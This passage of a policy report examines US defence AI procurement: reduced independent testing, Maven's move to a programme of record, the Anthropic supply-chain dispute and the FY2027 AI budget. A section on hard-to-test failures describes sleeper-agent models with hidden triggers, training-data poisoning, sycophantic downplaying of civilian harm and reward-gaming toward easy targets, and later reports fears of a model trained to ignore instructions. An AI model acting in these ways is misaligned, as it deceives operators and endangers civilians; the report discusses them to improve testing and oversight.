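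The 30-day rule for new models makes the shortage of time acute. Courtney finds that the services routinely take three to six months or longer just to authorise software to run on their networks. Hegseth has responded by removing what he sees as obstacles. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him describing barriers in areas including test and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". A team in the research and engineering office can waive any requirement that is not in law. In November 2025 Hegseth also ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements.

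There is a reasonable case for changing how the department tests. GAO found that the department's policies for most weapons spending largely did not provide for involving testers early or for repeated rounds of testing, although its software policies did better. In GAO's view, tests often just reveal problems that optimistic plans overlooked, even though programmes often blame the testing for their delays. Less testing would not make a system with such problems ready any sooner.

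Hegseth has also cut the number of people who check the tests. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after scandals including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. The services run the operational tests, and the office approves the plans for major programmes and judges whether the testing was adequate. Hegseth's May 2025 memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justified the cuts by saying an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

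The order cut the office from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts authorised civilian posts, which fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, for several reasons.

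A letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August gives more of the audit's findings. (Its starting figure of 126 civilian posts does not match GAO's table.) The remaining staff took on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. For about two months, they also could not access the central store of test data, which a contractor ran. Warren and her co-signatories oppose the cuts, but these findings are GAO's. According to the letter, by May 2026 the department had still not supplied any analysis to justify the reorganisation.

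Oversight is weakest for the department's fastest purchases. In the 2024 financial year, the office received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of the "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual acquisition steps. By February 2026, it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). GAO was also concerned that the services might be using this route to avoid operational testing.

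GAO concludes that the risk of undocumented shortfalls has risen, though none of this proves that worse systems have reached the troops. Outsiders are also less likely to find out about any shortfalls, because the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have also complained about disclosure at the Super Intelligence Office and want it to publish the kind of information its predecessor did.

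### Failures that ordinary tests can miss

Even a fully staffed office would miss some failures if it tested only one version of the software, and only with recorded data and neutral questions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several technical failures that researchers have observed in experiments with the most advanced AI models. The experiments show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen in military use.

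Stale data can make a correct detection useless. Suppose the launcher software receives a satellite image three hours after it was taken. The software correctly identifies a launcher and puts it on the map, but the launcher has probably left, since most stay for only two hours. A test that compares the software's labels with the contents of the images would score this as a success. To catch the problem, testers have to delay some of the reports and check whether the display warns the user. Models can also lose accuracy in service, as the 18th Airborne Corps found.

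An enemy can also deceive the software, most simply by feeding it false sensor signals. A more ambitious enemy might corrupt the training data so that the model learns subtly wrong behaviour. The hardest case to detect is a "sleeper agent", a model altered to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that such behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including red-teaming, in which testers attack the system. More ordinary tests would help little, because a sleeper agent would score well unless a test happened to contain the trigger. The ministry also has to control who can alter the model and its training data. The Department of Defense manual requires tests against poisoned data and attempts to evade detection, but those rules too leave out generative AI.

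Sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a problem mainly for systems that give advice in words. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that plays down its estimate of civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. A test with neutral questions would not reveal this, and users' ratings might favour the flattering answer. Testers could ask for the same estimate twice, once neutrally and once after mentioning that the commander is keen to approve the strike. The facts are the same, so any consistent difference between the answers measures the sycophancy.

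A related failure comes from rewarding the wrong thing in training. If developers reward a model for proposing targets that analysts confirm, it may learn to favour low-value targets that are easy to confirm. Its confirmation rate would then rise while its advice got worse.

An update can make a system better on average but worse at the task a unit depends on. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of lorries and 90 per cent of launchers, and an update changes those rates to 96 per cent for lorries and 70 per cent for launchers. If nine-tenths of the vehicles in the test set are lorries and the rest are launchers, the overall detection rate rises from 90 to 93.4 per cent. Testers would notice the drop in launcher detection only if they reported the two kinds of vehicle separately.

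The Department of Defense guidebook warns that AI systems in service could need substantial monitoring and retesting. Automated tests can repeat thousands of detections overnight, so monthly model updates need not overwhelm the people who test the model itself. Tests with users are much slower, but they matter after an update because analysts have learned where the old version tends to fail. They may still check lorries carefully and trust the software to find launchers, even if the new version makes different mistakes.

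## Contracts, suppliers and permanent programmes

Testers can hold a supplier to a requirement only if it is in the contract. If officials leave out the right to test each new version, for example, the supplier can refuse the tests or charge extra for them. The Defense Department has several ways to buy AI, and the faster ones generally leave officials less time, or less legal room, to write such terms.

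### Four ways to buy AI

The software acquisition pathway is a set of rules for running a programme, and officials can combine it with any kind of contract. The department introduced it in 2020 for software that developers release in frequent small versions. A programme on the pathway should have a usable version within a year of first receiving funds, and its users judge at least once a year whether the results are worth the cost. The programme starts from a short statement of needs, which officials revise as they learn, and skips most outside review of requirements. Such programmes were largely exempt from JCIDS even before the department abolished it.

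Prototype agreements, or "other transaction agreements", are mostly exempt from federal contracting rules. In July 2025 the department signed them with four leading AI companies, with a ceiling of $200 million each, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Companies can negotiate more freely over intellectual property and avoid the special accounting systems that government contracts can require, which attracts firms that don't usually sell to the military. GAO warns that the agreements may reduce accountability and transparency. They can also limit later competition. If companies competed for the prototype and it worked, the department can usually award the production work without a second competition, so a trial may determine who supplies a system for years.

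An enterprise licence is a single agreement that covers many units or a whole organisation. The US Army announced one with Palantir in 2025, worth up to $10 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). Units save months of negotiation and should pay less. However, a unit that can already use one product has little reason to compare it with others for its own task.

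Officials can also place task orders on an existing contract, which sets general terms and a spending ceiling in advance. The department bought the Maven Smart System under a 2024 contract with a ceiling of $480 million, and raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion a year later. The old terms may not fit the new purchase. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a generative AI tool for disaster planning because it would have missed its deadlines with a new one. Under the old terms, it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

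Agencies sometimes acquire AI without deciding to buy it. GAO describes a civilian agency that bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier included a chatbot without being asked. A planning tool on a military network could gain a language model in the same way, with no contract terms on its accuracy.

### What auditors found

In 2023 neither the US Department of Defense nor any of the services had guidance on how to buy AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). GAO recommended that the department write some and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then adapt it. The department agreed. By May 2025 it had published a general strategy for adopting AI and a plan for managing it, but its "decision aid" was still a draft under internal review. The services were waiting for the department, although some Navy commands had started to draft their own policies. GAO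 lists its recommendation to the department as partially addressed and its three recommendations to the services as open.

The White House budget office has since given more detail than the department. In its April 2025 guidance, it told agencies to include contract terms on data, intellectual property and dependence on one supplier, and to run independent tests on data the supplier cannot see. Agencies had until 29 December 2025 to update their own policies to match.

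For its 2026 study, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions: four at the Defense Department, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025 and interviewed the officials involved, as well as officials at the Commerce Department. They chose the cases for variety, so the results do not show how common each problem is. The study relies heavily on officials' accounts of their own programmes, and GAO says it is too early to tell which buying methods work best.

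Officials at all five agencies described the same six difficulties. They had too few technical experts, and struggled to secure rights to data and intellectual property. Acquisition was too slow for AI, and requirements and contract terms were hard to define. They were unsure how to test AI before and after buying it, and could not predict what it would cost. Staff on Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure for the Army, said the traditional plan of five years of development followed by maintenance does not fit AI.

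The most useful case is Maven, here meaning the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's (NGA) imagery analysis programme rather than Palantir's platform. NGA officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later found that they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries that this style of development needs, because the contracts did not define those deliveries clearly enough. They are now adding measures of model performance before they award follow-on contracts. The people running Maven concluded that they had needed some of the paperwork, although the programme's history is often told as proof that speed matters more. They also found it a cheap precaution to give several companies small contracts and test their products before committing to a large one.

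None of the four agencies with cases in the study required officials to record such lessons. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool for detecting suicide risk in 2023 because it added too little for its cost. The agency recorded no lessons, although it had several similar projects. FEMA officials noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage confused different types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike its training images. They did not document this, and FEMA renewed the contract for another year before retiring the tool. GAO recommended that the Defense Department require officials to collect lessons, including good contract clauses, and share them through a government-wide repository. The department agreed. Collecting and sharing lessons would cost little, but it will help less with systems like Maven if the most important lessons are classified.

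### Maven becomes a permanent programme

Project Maven began under the undersecretary for intelligence and security. In 2022 the US defence department started to divide most of it between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the central AI office. The move stalled that autumn because Congress had not passed a full budget, and a continuing resolution kept spending at the previous level and blocked money for new initiatives. *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) quotes Margaret Palmieri, then the AI office's deputy head, calling this "the one thing that has prevented the whole transition". NGA's part became a programme of record in 2023, according to Palantir, but the Maven Smart System did not, even as its use spread.

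Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that change on 9 March 2026, with a deadline of 30 September, the end of the financial year. His memo moves management of the platform from NGA to a Maven programme office within the central AI office. The Army handles future contracts with Palantir, and the undersecretary for research and engineering takes over authorising the system to run on military networks. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that Feinberg also asked for a plan to speed up the wider effort to connect sensors, weapons and commanders, which could include moving Maven permanently to a new office.

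It is not publicly clear whether the department met the deadline. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered. In November, Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) listed the platform among the programmes the renamed office supports.

The new status gives Maven a place in the five-year budget and signals to the services that they should take responsibility for training and maintenance. Probasco told DefenseScoop that this signal was the main reason for the status, and that Maven had no formalised training without it. That is a serious problem for calibrated reliance, since many of Maven's 100,000 users may never have learned where it tends to fail. But Probasco also thinks Maven grew so fast because it had very little structure, and worries that the new status could stifle it.

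The programme is built around Palantir's product, and a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that making it the military's main command platform would "lock them in for a decade". Programme-of-record status does not legally guarantee Palantir the work, since the department could hold a new competition. The status also does not certify that a system has passed any test.

### The dispute with Anthropic

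The department depends on more than one company for Maven. The platform used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and in early 2026 Claude was the only such model on the military's classified systems. Claude reached those systems through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, but it refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. This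 chronology comes from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Officials said that the military could not argue with a supplier over individual uses, before or after an operation, and that only the law should set limits. Anthropic said it would not let customers use its model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. As worded, neither prohibition covers ordinary decision support, in which a person approves each target. But a change of settings can remove that approval step, as the Patriot missile's two modes show, so the prohibitions could have mattered later.

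The department acted under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, permanently blocked one designation. She found that the department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that her ruling leaves the department free to stop buying Claude.

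On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary nearly unchecked power over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The central question is whether a company's refusal to accept a contract term is a good reason to fear that it would tamper with its product.

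The request still seemed to be undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work.

### How dependence builds up

Removing Claude has been a rare public test of how hard it is to change supplier. MeriTalk reported that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, expected little disruption because the department was already bringing in other models. *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (Axios, 2026) quotes another official, who admitted that rival models "are just behind" for specialised government uses. Hegseth first allowed six months for the removal. An order of 6 March set a limit of 180 days, and a second memo, stamped 2 April, again allowed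 180 days, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Huamani's report of the September ruling suggests that the removal was still going on more than 200 days after the first order.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that retraining people who have learned to rely on Claude will take much longer than replacing the model. They will also have to learn the new model's typical mistakes, as they would after any update. Claude was only one component of Maven, and replacing Maven itself would also mean moving the map, the data connections and the approval process.

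Data rights often determine whether a rival supplier can compete. Officials on the more established projects GAO reviewed said the government should prioritise owning its data over owning algorithms. For a targeting system, the valuable data probably includes analysts' corrections, because a new supplier could use them to train and test a replacement. NGA held a two-day meeting of lawyers, contracting staff and programme staff to settle what rights Maven needed, and its officials still wanted more training afterwards. FEMA failed to obtain certain rights at the start and could not share its damage model's results with other agencies.

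Prices are easiest to resist before anyone depends on the product. One proposal for targeting software on the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year. That came to more than $500 million a year for the fleet, which implies at least 1,667 vehicles. The Army rejected it and is looking for cheaper licences. It would have had a weaker hand if crews were already using the software. Paying for use instead of for each licence saves money when many people use a system only occasionally, and the General Services Administration chose this for its own chatbot service. For the military, though, the bill would rise in wartime, as Maven's use did in 2026. (In August the department also told its agencies to find uses for Palantir software under a no-bid arrangement worth up to $244 million, as Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid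 work*, reported.)

The department has another reason to worry about who controls updates. Fortune (2026) reported Michael as saying that a rogue developer could "poison the model" or train it to ignore instructions. This could happen at any supplier, including one that accepts every lawful use. To guard against it, the department needs the right to inspect, test and delay each update, because contract language about permitted uses does little to prevent it. The department needs the same rights in case an ordinary update makes the advice worse.

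In the invented launcher example, the command could limit its dependence with terms like these:

| Source of dependence | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Data | The command owns the merged picture and its analysts' corrections, and can export both in a documented format |
| Price | The supplier fixes prices for five years, including a rate for heavy wartime use |
| Updates | The supplier gives 14 days' notice, and the command can test, delay or reverse any update |
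| Replacement | The command can change the language model without changing the map, and the supplier helps any successor for six months |
| Permitted uses | The supplier lists every restriction before signature and cannot add others during the contract |

Suppliers will charge for some of these terms. The terms are cheapest to get before the first large order, when officials are also under most pressure to move quickly.

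### The case for one platform

A common platform also reduces the work of connecting systems. Engineers must build and maintain 28 connections to link eight systems directly to one another, but only eight to link them all to one platform. For ten systems, the figures are 45 and ten. Officers who move between commands can keep using the software they know, and a headquarters can share its operational picture with its neighbours without retyping data. Maven has an advantage as a common platform because every combatant command already used it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Switching to several competing platforms could bring back the disconnected screens that Maven replaced.

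These advantages come mostly from sharing data and a map, so they do not require a single supplier for the models that detect targets or answer questions. Michael favours having several language models available, "ideally all options". The department could keep one platform and make suppliers compete to provide the models, provided that it owns the data and the connections between the parts. Using several models would also help to catch mistakes, because if every command uses the same detector, they all share its blind spots and have no second set of results to compare.

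## Budgeting across the development chain

US Defense Department officials normally have to plan funding for independent tests, second suppliers and user training about two years before they can spend it, and they can spend each dollar only on certain kinds of things. These rules suit ships and aircraft, which take years to build and change slowly afterwards, much better than AI software, which suppliers update every few months.

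### The budget cycle

The department's budget cycle has four parts: planning, programming, budgeting and execution. In planning, senior officials turn the defence strategy into a list of priorities. In programming, the services and agencies choose what to fund over the next five years. In budgeting, the plan for the first of those years becomes a detailed request, which the president sends to Congress. In execution, the department spends the money. A US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2029 starts on 1 October 2028.

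Suppose the headquarters in the invented launcher example discovers in autumn 2026 that it needs merging software. The services will already have submitted their plans for fiscal 2028, so the need would normally go into the plan for fiscal 2029.

| When | What normally happens |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2026 | The headquarters identifies the need while the Pentagon reviews the plans for 2028 |
| Early 2027 | Senior officials issue guidance for 2029 |
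| Summer 2027 | The services submit their plans for 2029 to 2033 |
| Autumn 2027 | The Pentagon reviews those plans and settles its 2029 budget |
| February 2028 | The president sends the 2029 request to Congress |
| October 2028 | Fiscal 2029 begins, and the money arrives if Congress has passed the budget |

The dates often slip. The White House released its 2027 request on 3 April 2026, about two months late, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. When Congress is late too, as it often is, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps spending near the previous year's level. In fiscal 2025 the military operated under one for the full year for the first time in its history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations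 Bill, 2027*.

Hegseth wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their release, but the money for the launcher software would take 24 months. If the supplier replaced its model every six months, the model the headquarters saw in autumn 2026 would be four versions old when the money arrived. A budget request should therefore describe the task, include enough money for regular updates and tests, and leave the choice of model until later.

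Officials can get money more quickly by moving limited sums between programmes or asking Congress for permission to move larger ones. In an emergency, the president can request a supplemental budget. A programme with a broad description can also take on new work without waiting for a new line in the budget. Maven spread for years before Feinberg promised it "stable funding and resourcing" in a March memo, as Bloomberg Government reported. But money found in these quicker ways often comes out of another programme, sometimes before anyone has compared the two.

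### Categories of money and the software pilot

Congress divides the defence budget into appropriation categories, each restricted to a set purpose. Three matter most for software. Research money pays for developing and testing something new, and officials generally have two years to commit it. Procurement money buys finished equipment, and officials have three years to commit it. Operation and maintenance money pays for running costs such as fuel, repairs, training and subscriptions, and officials usually have one year to commit it.

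A missile passes through these categories roughly in order, as engineers develop it, a factory builds it and a unit maintains it. Software that changes continuously is in all three at once. Suppose the launcher programme has $4 million of research money to connect the sensors, $3 million of procurement money for servers, and $3 million of operating money for licences and support. After a trial, its engineers find that renting cloud computing would work better than buying servers. Renting is normally an operating cost, so the programme cannot simply use the $3 million for servers, even though the total bill would be no higher.

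Updates raise the same difficulty. Fixing a fault is maintenance, but teaching the software to recognise a new kind of launcher is development. A monthly update may do both, and someone has to decide which account pays for which engineering hours. If the operating money has run out, the programme may put off a repair while it still has research money it can't spend on repairs.

In fiscal 2021 Congress began a pilot that lets chosen software programmes pay for development, purchase and upkeep from a single budget. The pilot is one of eight "budget activities" into which the Department of Defense divides its research appropriation. It has stayed small, with the department spending $879 million through it in 2024 and receiving $295 million for 2025. For 2026 the department requested $1.06 billion, including $233 million from a special budget bill. This was less than 1 per cent of its total research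 request.

The pilot would solve the launcher programme's problem with the servers, but the money would not arrive any sooner because the programme would still need a place in the annual budget. Combining the budget categories can also make it harder for Congress to see when a programme that was supposed to be finished is still paying for development, unless the programme reports what it spent on each kind of work.

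The Joint Acceleration Reserve addresses a different obstacle. A new project usually has to take money from an existing one, whose owners will defend it. The reserve, which the requirements and resourcing board helps to allocate, is money that no programme has claimed. It should help a solution that did well in experiments but has no service behind it, such as software for merging three services' reports. It is less clear how much time the reserve saves, because the board works to the budget calendar, which may not match the date when an experiment succeeds, and Congress still has to provide the money. Legislators tend to be wary of funds without a named purpose, and the reserve has none until it is allocated.

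### The $58.5 billion request

For fiscal 2027 the department requested $58.5 billion for AI and for joint command and control, the effort to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across the services. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives this breakdown, to which the shares are an addition:

| Purpose | $ billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 46.0 | 78.6% |
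| Applying AI in military systems and offices | 6.8 | 11.6% |
| Maven and the Joint Fires Network | 2.3 | 3.9% |
| Research on AI techniques | 2.2 | 3.8% |
| Not itemised | 1.2 | 2.1% |
| Total | 58.5 | 100% |

The four listed items add up to $57.3 billion. Rounding could explain at most about $0.25 billion of the difference, so the list probably leaves out some smaller items.

The total is 4 per cent of the department's $1.45 trillion request, but it overstates planned AI spending for one year because the $46 billion for infrastructure is a "multi-year" investment, while the other items appear as ordinary requests for 2027. If the department spread the infrastructure money evenly over an assumed five years, it would spend $9.2 billion a year on it. Yearly AI spending would then be about $21.7 billion, and infrastructure would be 42 per cent of it instead of 79 per cent.

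The infrastructure money would pay for government-owned supercomputers in secure data centres, regional centres near the combatant commands, and small computing units in containers for forces in the field. Some of it would go to facilities that contractors own and run. The department argues that its offices now waste money by buying separate clusters of AI chips as they need them. Owning more of its computers could also make it less dependent on commercial cloud companies, and a container beside a headquarters might keep decision-support software running if an enemy cut the link to a distant data centre. However, nearly four-fifths of the request is for computing, which does not by itself make the advice more accurate.

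Congress approves most defence money each year in an appropriations act, as "discretionary" spending. The department instead requested the $46 billion for infrastructure as part of $350 billion in "mandatory" spending, which it hoped to get from a separate reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. About a quarter of the whole defence request depends on that bill, according to Defense One's *Key Army efforts pinned to lawmakers’ taste for a new reconciliation bill* (2026). Congress had put defence money in such a bill only once before, in 2025.

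The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the infrastructure money among three accounts:

| Account | $ billion | Share of the $46 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement, Office of the Secretary ("Major Equipment, OSD") | 29.5 | 64% |
| Operation and maintenance, Defense Information Systems Agency | 12.3 | 27% |
| Procurement, Defense Information Systems Agency | 4.2 | 9% |

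Only the smallest of the three amounts, $4.2 billion, is in a budget line with AI in its name. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* noted that this line had received nothing in 2025 or 2026 and contained no discretionary money for 2027. A reader who searched the procurement list for AI could miss the $29.5 billion, which is in a general equipment line that also includes $1 billion for an investment fund.

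According to the Congressional Research Service, Jules Hurst, then the department's acting comptroller, said the department had requested mandatory money for "things that were kind of a one-time plus up". Building a data centre fits that description, but more than a quarter of the infrastructure money is in an operating account, which normally pays for recurring costs such as electricity, staff and rented capacity. AI chips also go out of date within a few years. If Congress provided the money only once, the department would have to cover these costs from later annual budgets or be left with expensive buildings and ageing computers.

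Two smaller AI items also depend on the reconciliation bill: $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for "pace-setting projects" meant to show quick results. If the $58.5 billion includes both, $48.9 billion of it (84 per cent) depends on the bill.

### How much of it is for Maven

Published figures for Maven in 2027 range from $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion, and they cover different things. The $2.3 billion in the overview is for both Maven and the Joint Fires Network, which passes targeting data between the services. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* reports that the more detailed budget documents list over $2 billion for "Mission Command Applications", including more than $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven. Another $60 million is for a virtual command centre that users with poor connections can open in a browser.

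The simplest explanation is that the $2.3 billion is this line plus up to $0.3 billion from elsewhere, probably for the Joint Fires Network. The $1.5 billion is then the part of the line that most clearly belongs to Maven. Maven's full cost is higher, because the same line also pays for connecting new data sources, cloud computing, and other companies' work building applications that run on Maven.

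isstracker.pl's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* reported that the $2.3 billion covers five years, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed documents. The department plans to request more than $1.9 billion for Mission Command Applications in every year from 2028 to 2031. With the 2027 request, that makes at least $9.6 billion over five years, about four times the reported sum. The overview also marks its multi-year investments as such, and it does not mark this one. The $2.3 billion is therefore almost certainly for 2027 alone.

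| Fiscal year | Mission Command Applications |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Over $103 million |
| 2026 | Over $240 million |
| 2027 (request) | Over $2 billion |
| 2028 to 2031 (plan) | Over $1.9 billion a year |

The budget line would grow about eightfold in one year. The documents attribute the increase to Maven's change from a "rapidly deployed product" to a programme of record. That status was supposed to bring stability, and the plan hardly varies for five years, but Congress provides the money one year at a time and officials can revise the later years in every cycle.

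The request for more than $1.5 billion in one year also exceeds the existing Maven contract's ceiling of about $1.3 billion for the period to 2029. The department would have to raise the ceiling again or use another agreement. According to isstracker.pl, analysts at the investment firm William Blair expect the money to go through the US Army's $10 billion agreement with Palantir.

### Visible and hidden costs

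The next table lists each stage of a decision-support system, from research to upkeep, with the type of funding that usually pays for it and what the 2027 figures show.

| Stage | Usual kind of money | What the 2027 figures show |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Research | $2.2 billion for AI techniques |
| Data | Research or operating | No separate figure in the AI total |
| Computing | Procurement or operating | $46 billion, plus cloud costs inside the Maven line |
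| Integration | Research or operating | Part of the $6.8 billion for applying AI, and part of the Maven line |
| Testing | Research | No separate figure in the AI total |
| Licences | Operating | Over $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven |
| Training | Operating, and military pay | No separate figure in the AI total |
| Upkeep | Operating | Mixed with licences and engineering support |

Research, computing and Maven licences are easy to find in the budget, while data, testing and training are mostly funded from larger accounts. These less visible stages largely determine whether users can rely on a system to the right degree. They are also easier to cut, because few people outside a test team will notice the loss of a month of trials. A legislator who cuts Maven licences will hear from every command that uses the system.

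Data is expensive partly because people have to be paid to prepare it. The overview book names a War Data Platform, which is meant to connect the department's data. But when an analyst spends an afternoon correcting labels on images of launchers, the cost is recorded as part of the analyst's salary, and no budget line shows the cost of the corrections.

The Department of War promises money to evaluate AI tools "in real time" so that it can drop models that perform badly. The documents behind the Maven budget line include a promise of "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". Both aims are sensible, but neither comes with a figure that outsiders could compare with the cost of the systems being tested. For scale, the $300 million a year that Hegseth expected to save by shrinking the independent test office is about 0.5 per cent of the $58.5 billion.

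The cost of training is mostly staff time. If each of Maven's 100,000 users spent one day learning where the system tends to fail, that would take 100,000 working days, or roughly 400 years of one person's work. The department would pay for nearly all of it through ordinary salaries. By comparison, the $1.5 billion for wider access comes to $15,000 per user, or $7,500 if the number of users doubles. A ministry that looked only at the licence line in its budget would conclude that training was free, and might not notice if no one had been trained.

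A useful budget for the launcher programme would show all eight stages together, whichever accounts pay for them. Officials could then see, for example, that a cheaper licence had doubled the analysts' work checking entries.

### What Congress has done

Congress had not passed a full-year defence budget for 2027 by 8 December 2026, more than two months into the fiscal year. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June and sent it to the full House, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 16 November.

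The Senate bill would give the department nearly $1.1 trillion in discretionary money. This includes nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time mandatory money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*. The committee's total is almost the same as the administration's discretionary request, so it funded these items by taking money from others.

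Little of the $69 billion can have gone to AI infrastructure. New multi-year munitions contracts take $40.6 billion, the Golden Dome missile defence programme $9.4 billion and the F-35 fighter $5.7 billion. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else, less than a third of what the infrastructure would cost. Most of the AI money would still need a reconciliation bill, which may now be harder to pass. The administration had requested slightly more mandatory money for munitions ($47 billion) than for AI infrastructure, and munitions were probably easier to defend while the war was using them up. If annual appropriations pay for munitions, the case for a reconciliation bill becomes weaker.

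The committee objects to paying for lasting needs with one-time money, and wrote that progress on its priorities would not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". It also pointed out that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation act, the department had committed only half of the defence money in it. This is fair evidence that mandatory money isn't always faster, but it does not prove that the money was unnecessary, since officials may have planned to spend it over several years. The committee also points out that continuing resolutions do not extend mandatory programmes, so a data centre funded this way could lose its money while the annual budget was also late.

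A continuing resolution was in force until 11 December. On 8 December the House Appropriations Committee released a bill to extend it, with full-year budgets only for Congress, military construction and veterans' affairs (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*, 2026). The bill would move the deadline to 19 March 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026).

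An extension would sharply reduce the money available for Maven's expansion. By 19 March, 170 days into the fiscal year, the Mission Command Applications line would have received about $112 million at the 2026 rate of $240 million a year, compared with more than $930 million at the requested rate. Congress can write exceptions, and the department can move some money from other programmes, but otherwise the eightfold increase would have to wait until spring at the earliest.

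Congress also passes a separate defence authorisation act each year, which sets policy and approves programmes but does not fund them. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also dates from 8 December. Any AI programmes it approves would still need an appropriation.

### Competition with training and maintenance

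The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, put pressure on the operating accounts that pay for much of the military's software. In July, Lackey (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that Congress should give AI software its own protected funding. Lackey wrote on behalf of Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to several combatant commands, and he acknowledged the company's commercial interest.

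He points out that commands buy most of their software tools with operating money, so licences compete with training, repairs and fuel. Hurst told Congress in May that the war had cost $29 billion so far. The department admitted that this figure was incomplete, and CSIS later estimated $34 billion to $42 billion. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, said his budget had not been prepared for the war and that the service was already cutting exercises, flying hours and recruit training. Such pressure normally comes in September, at the end of the fiscal year.

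On 24 June the White House requested a supplemental budget of $87.6 billion. The Defense Department would get $67.1 billion of it, according to *Hegseth, Caine testify in support of supplemental budget request* (Olay, 2026). The request included $17.3 billion for operating costs and $21 billion for munitions. According to Lackey, it had no dedicated money for AI software, only $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" with no further detail. He wanted Congress to add an explicit budget line for buying AI software.

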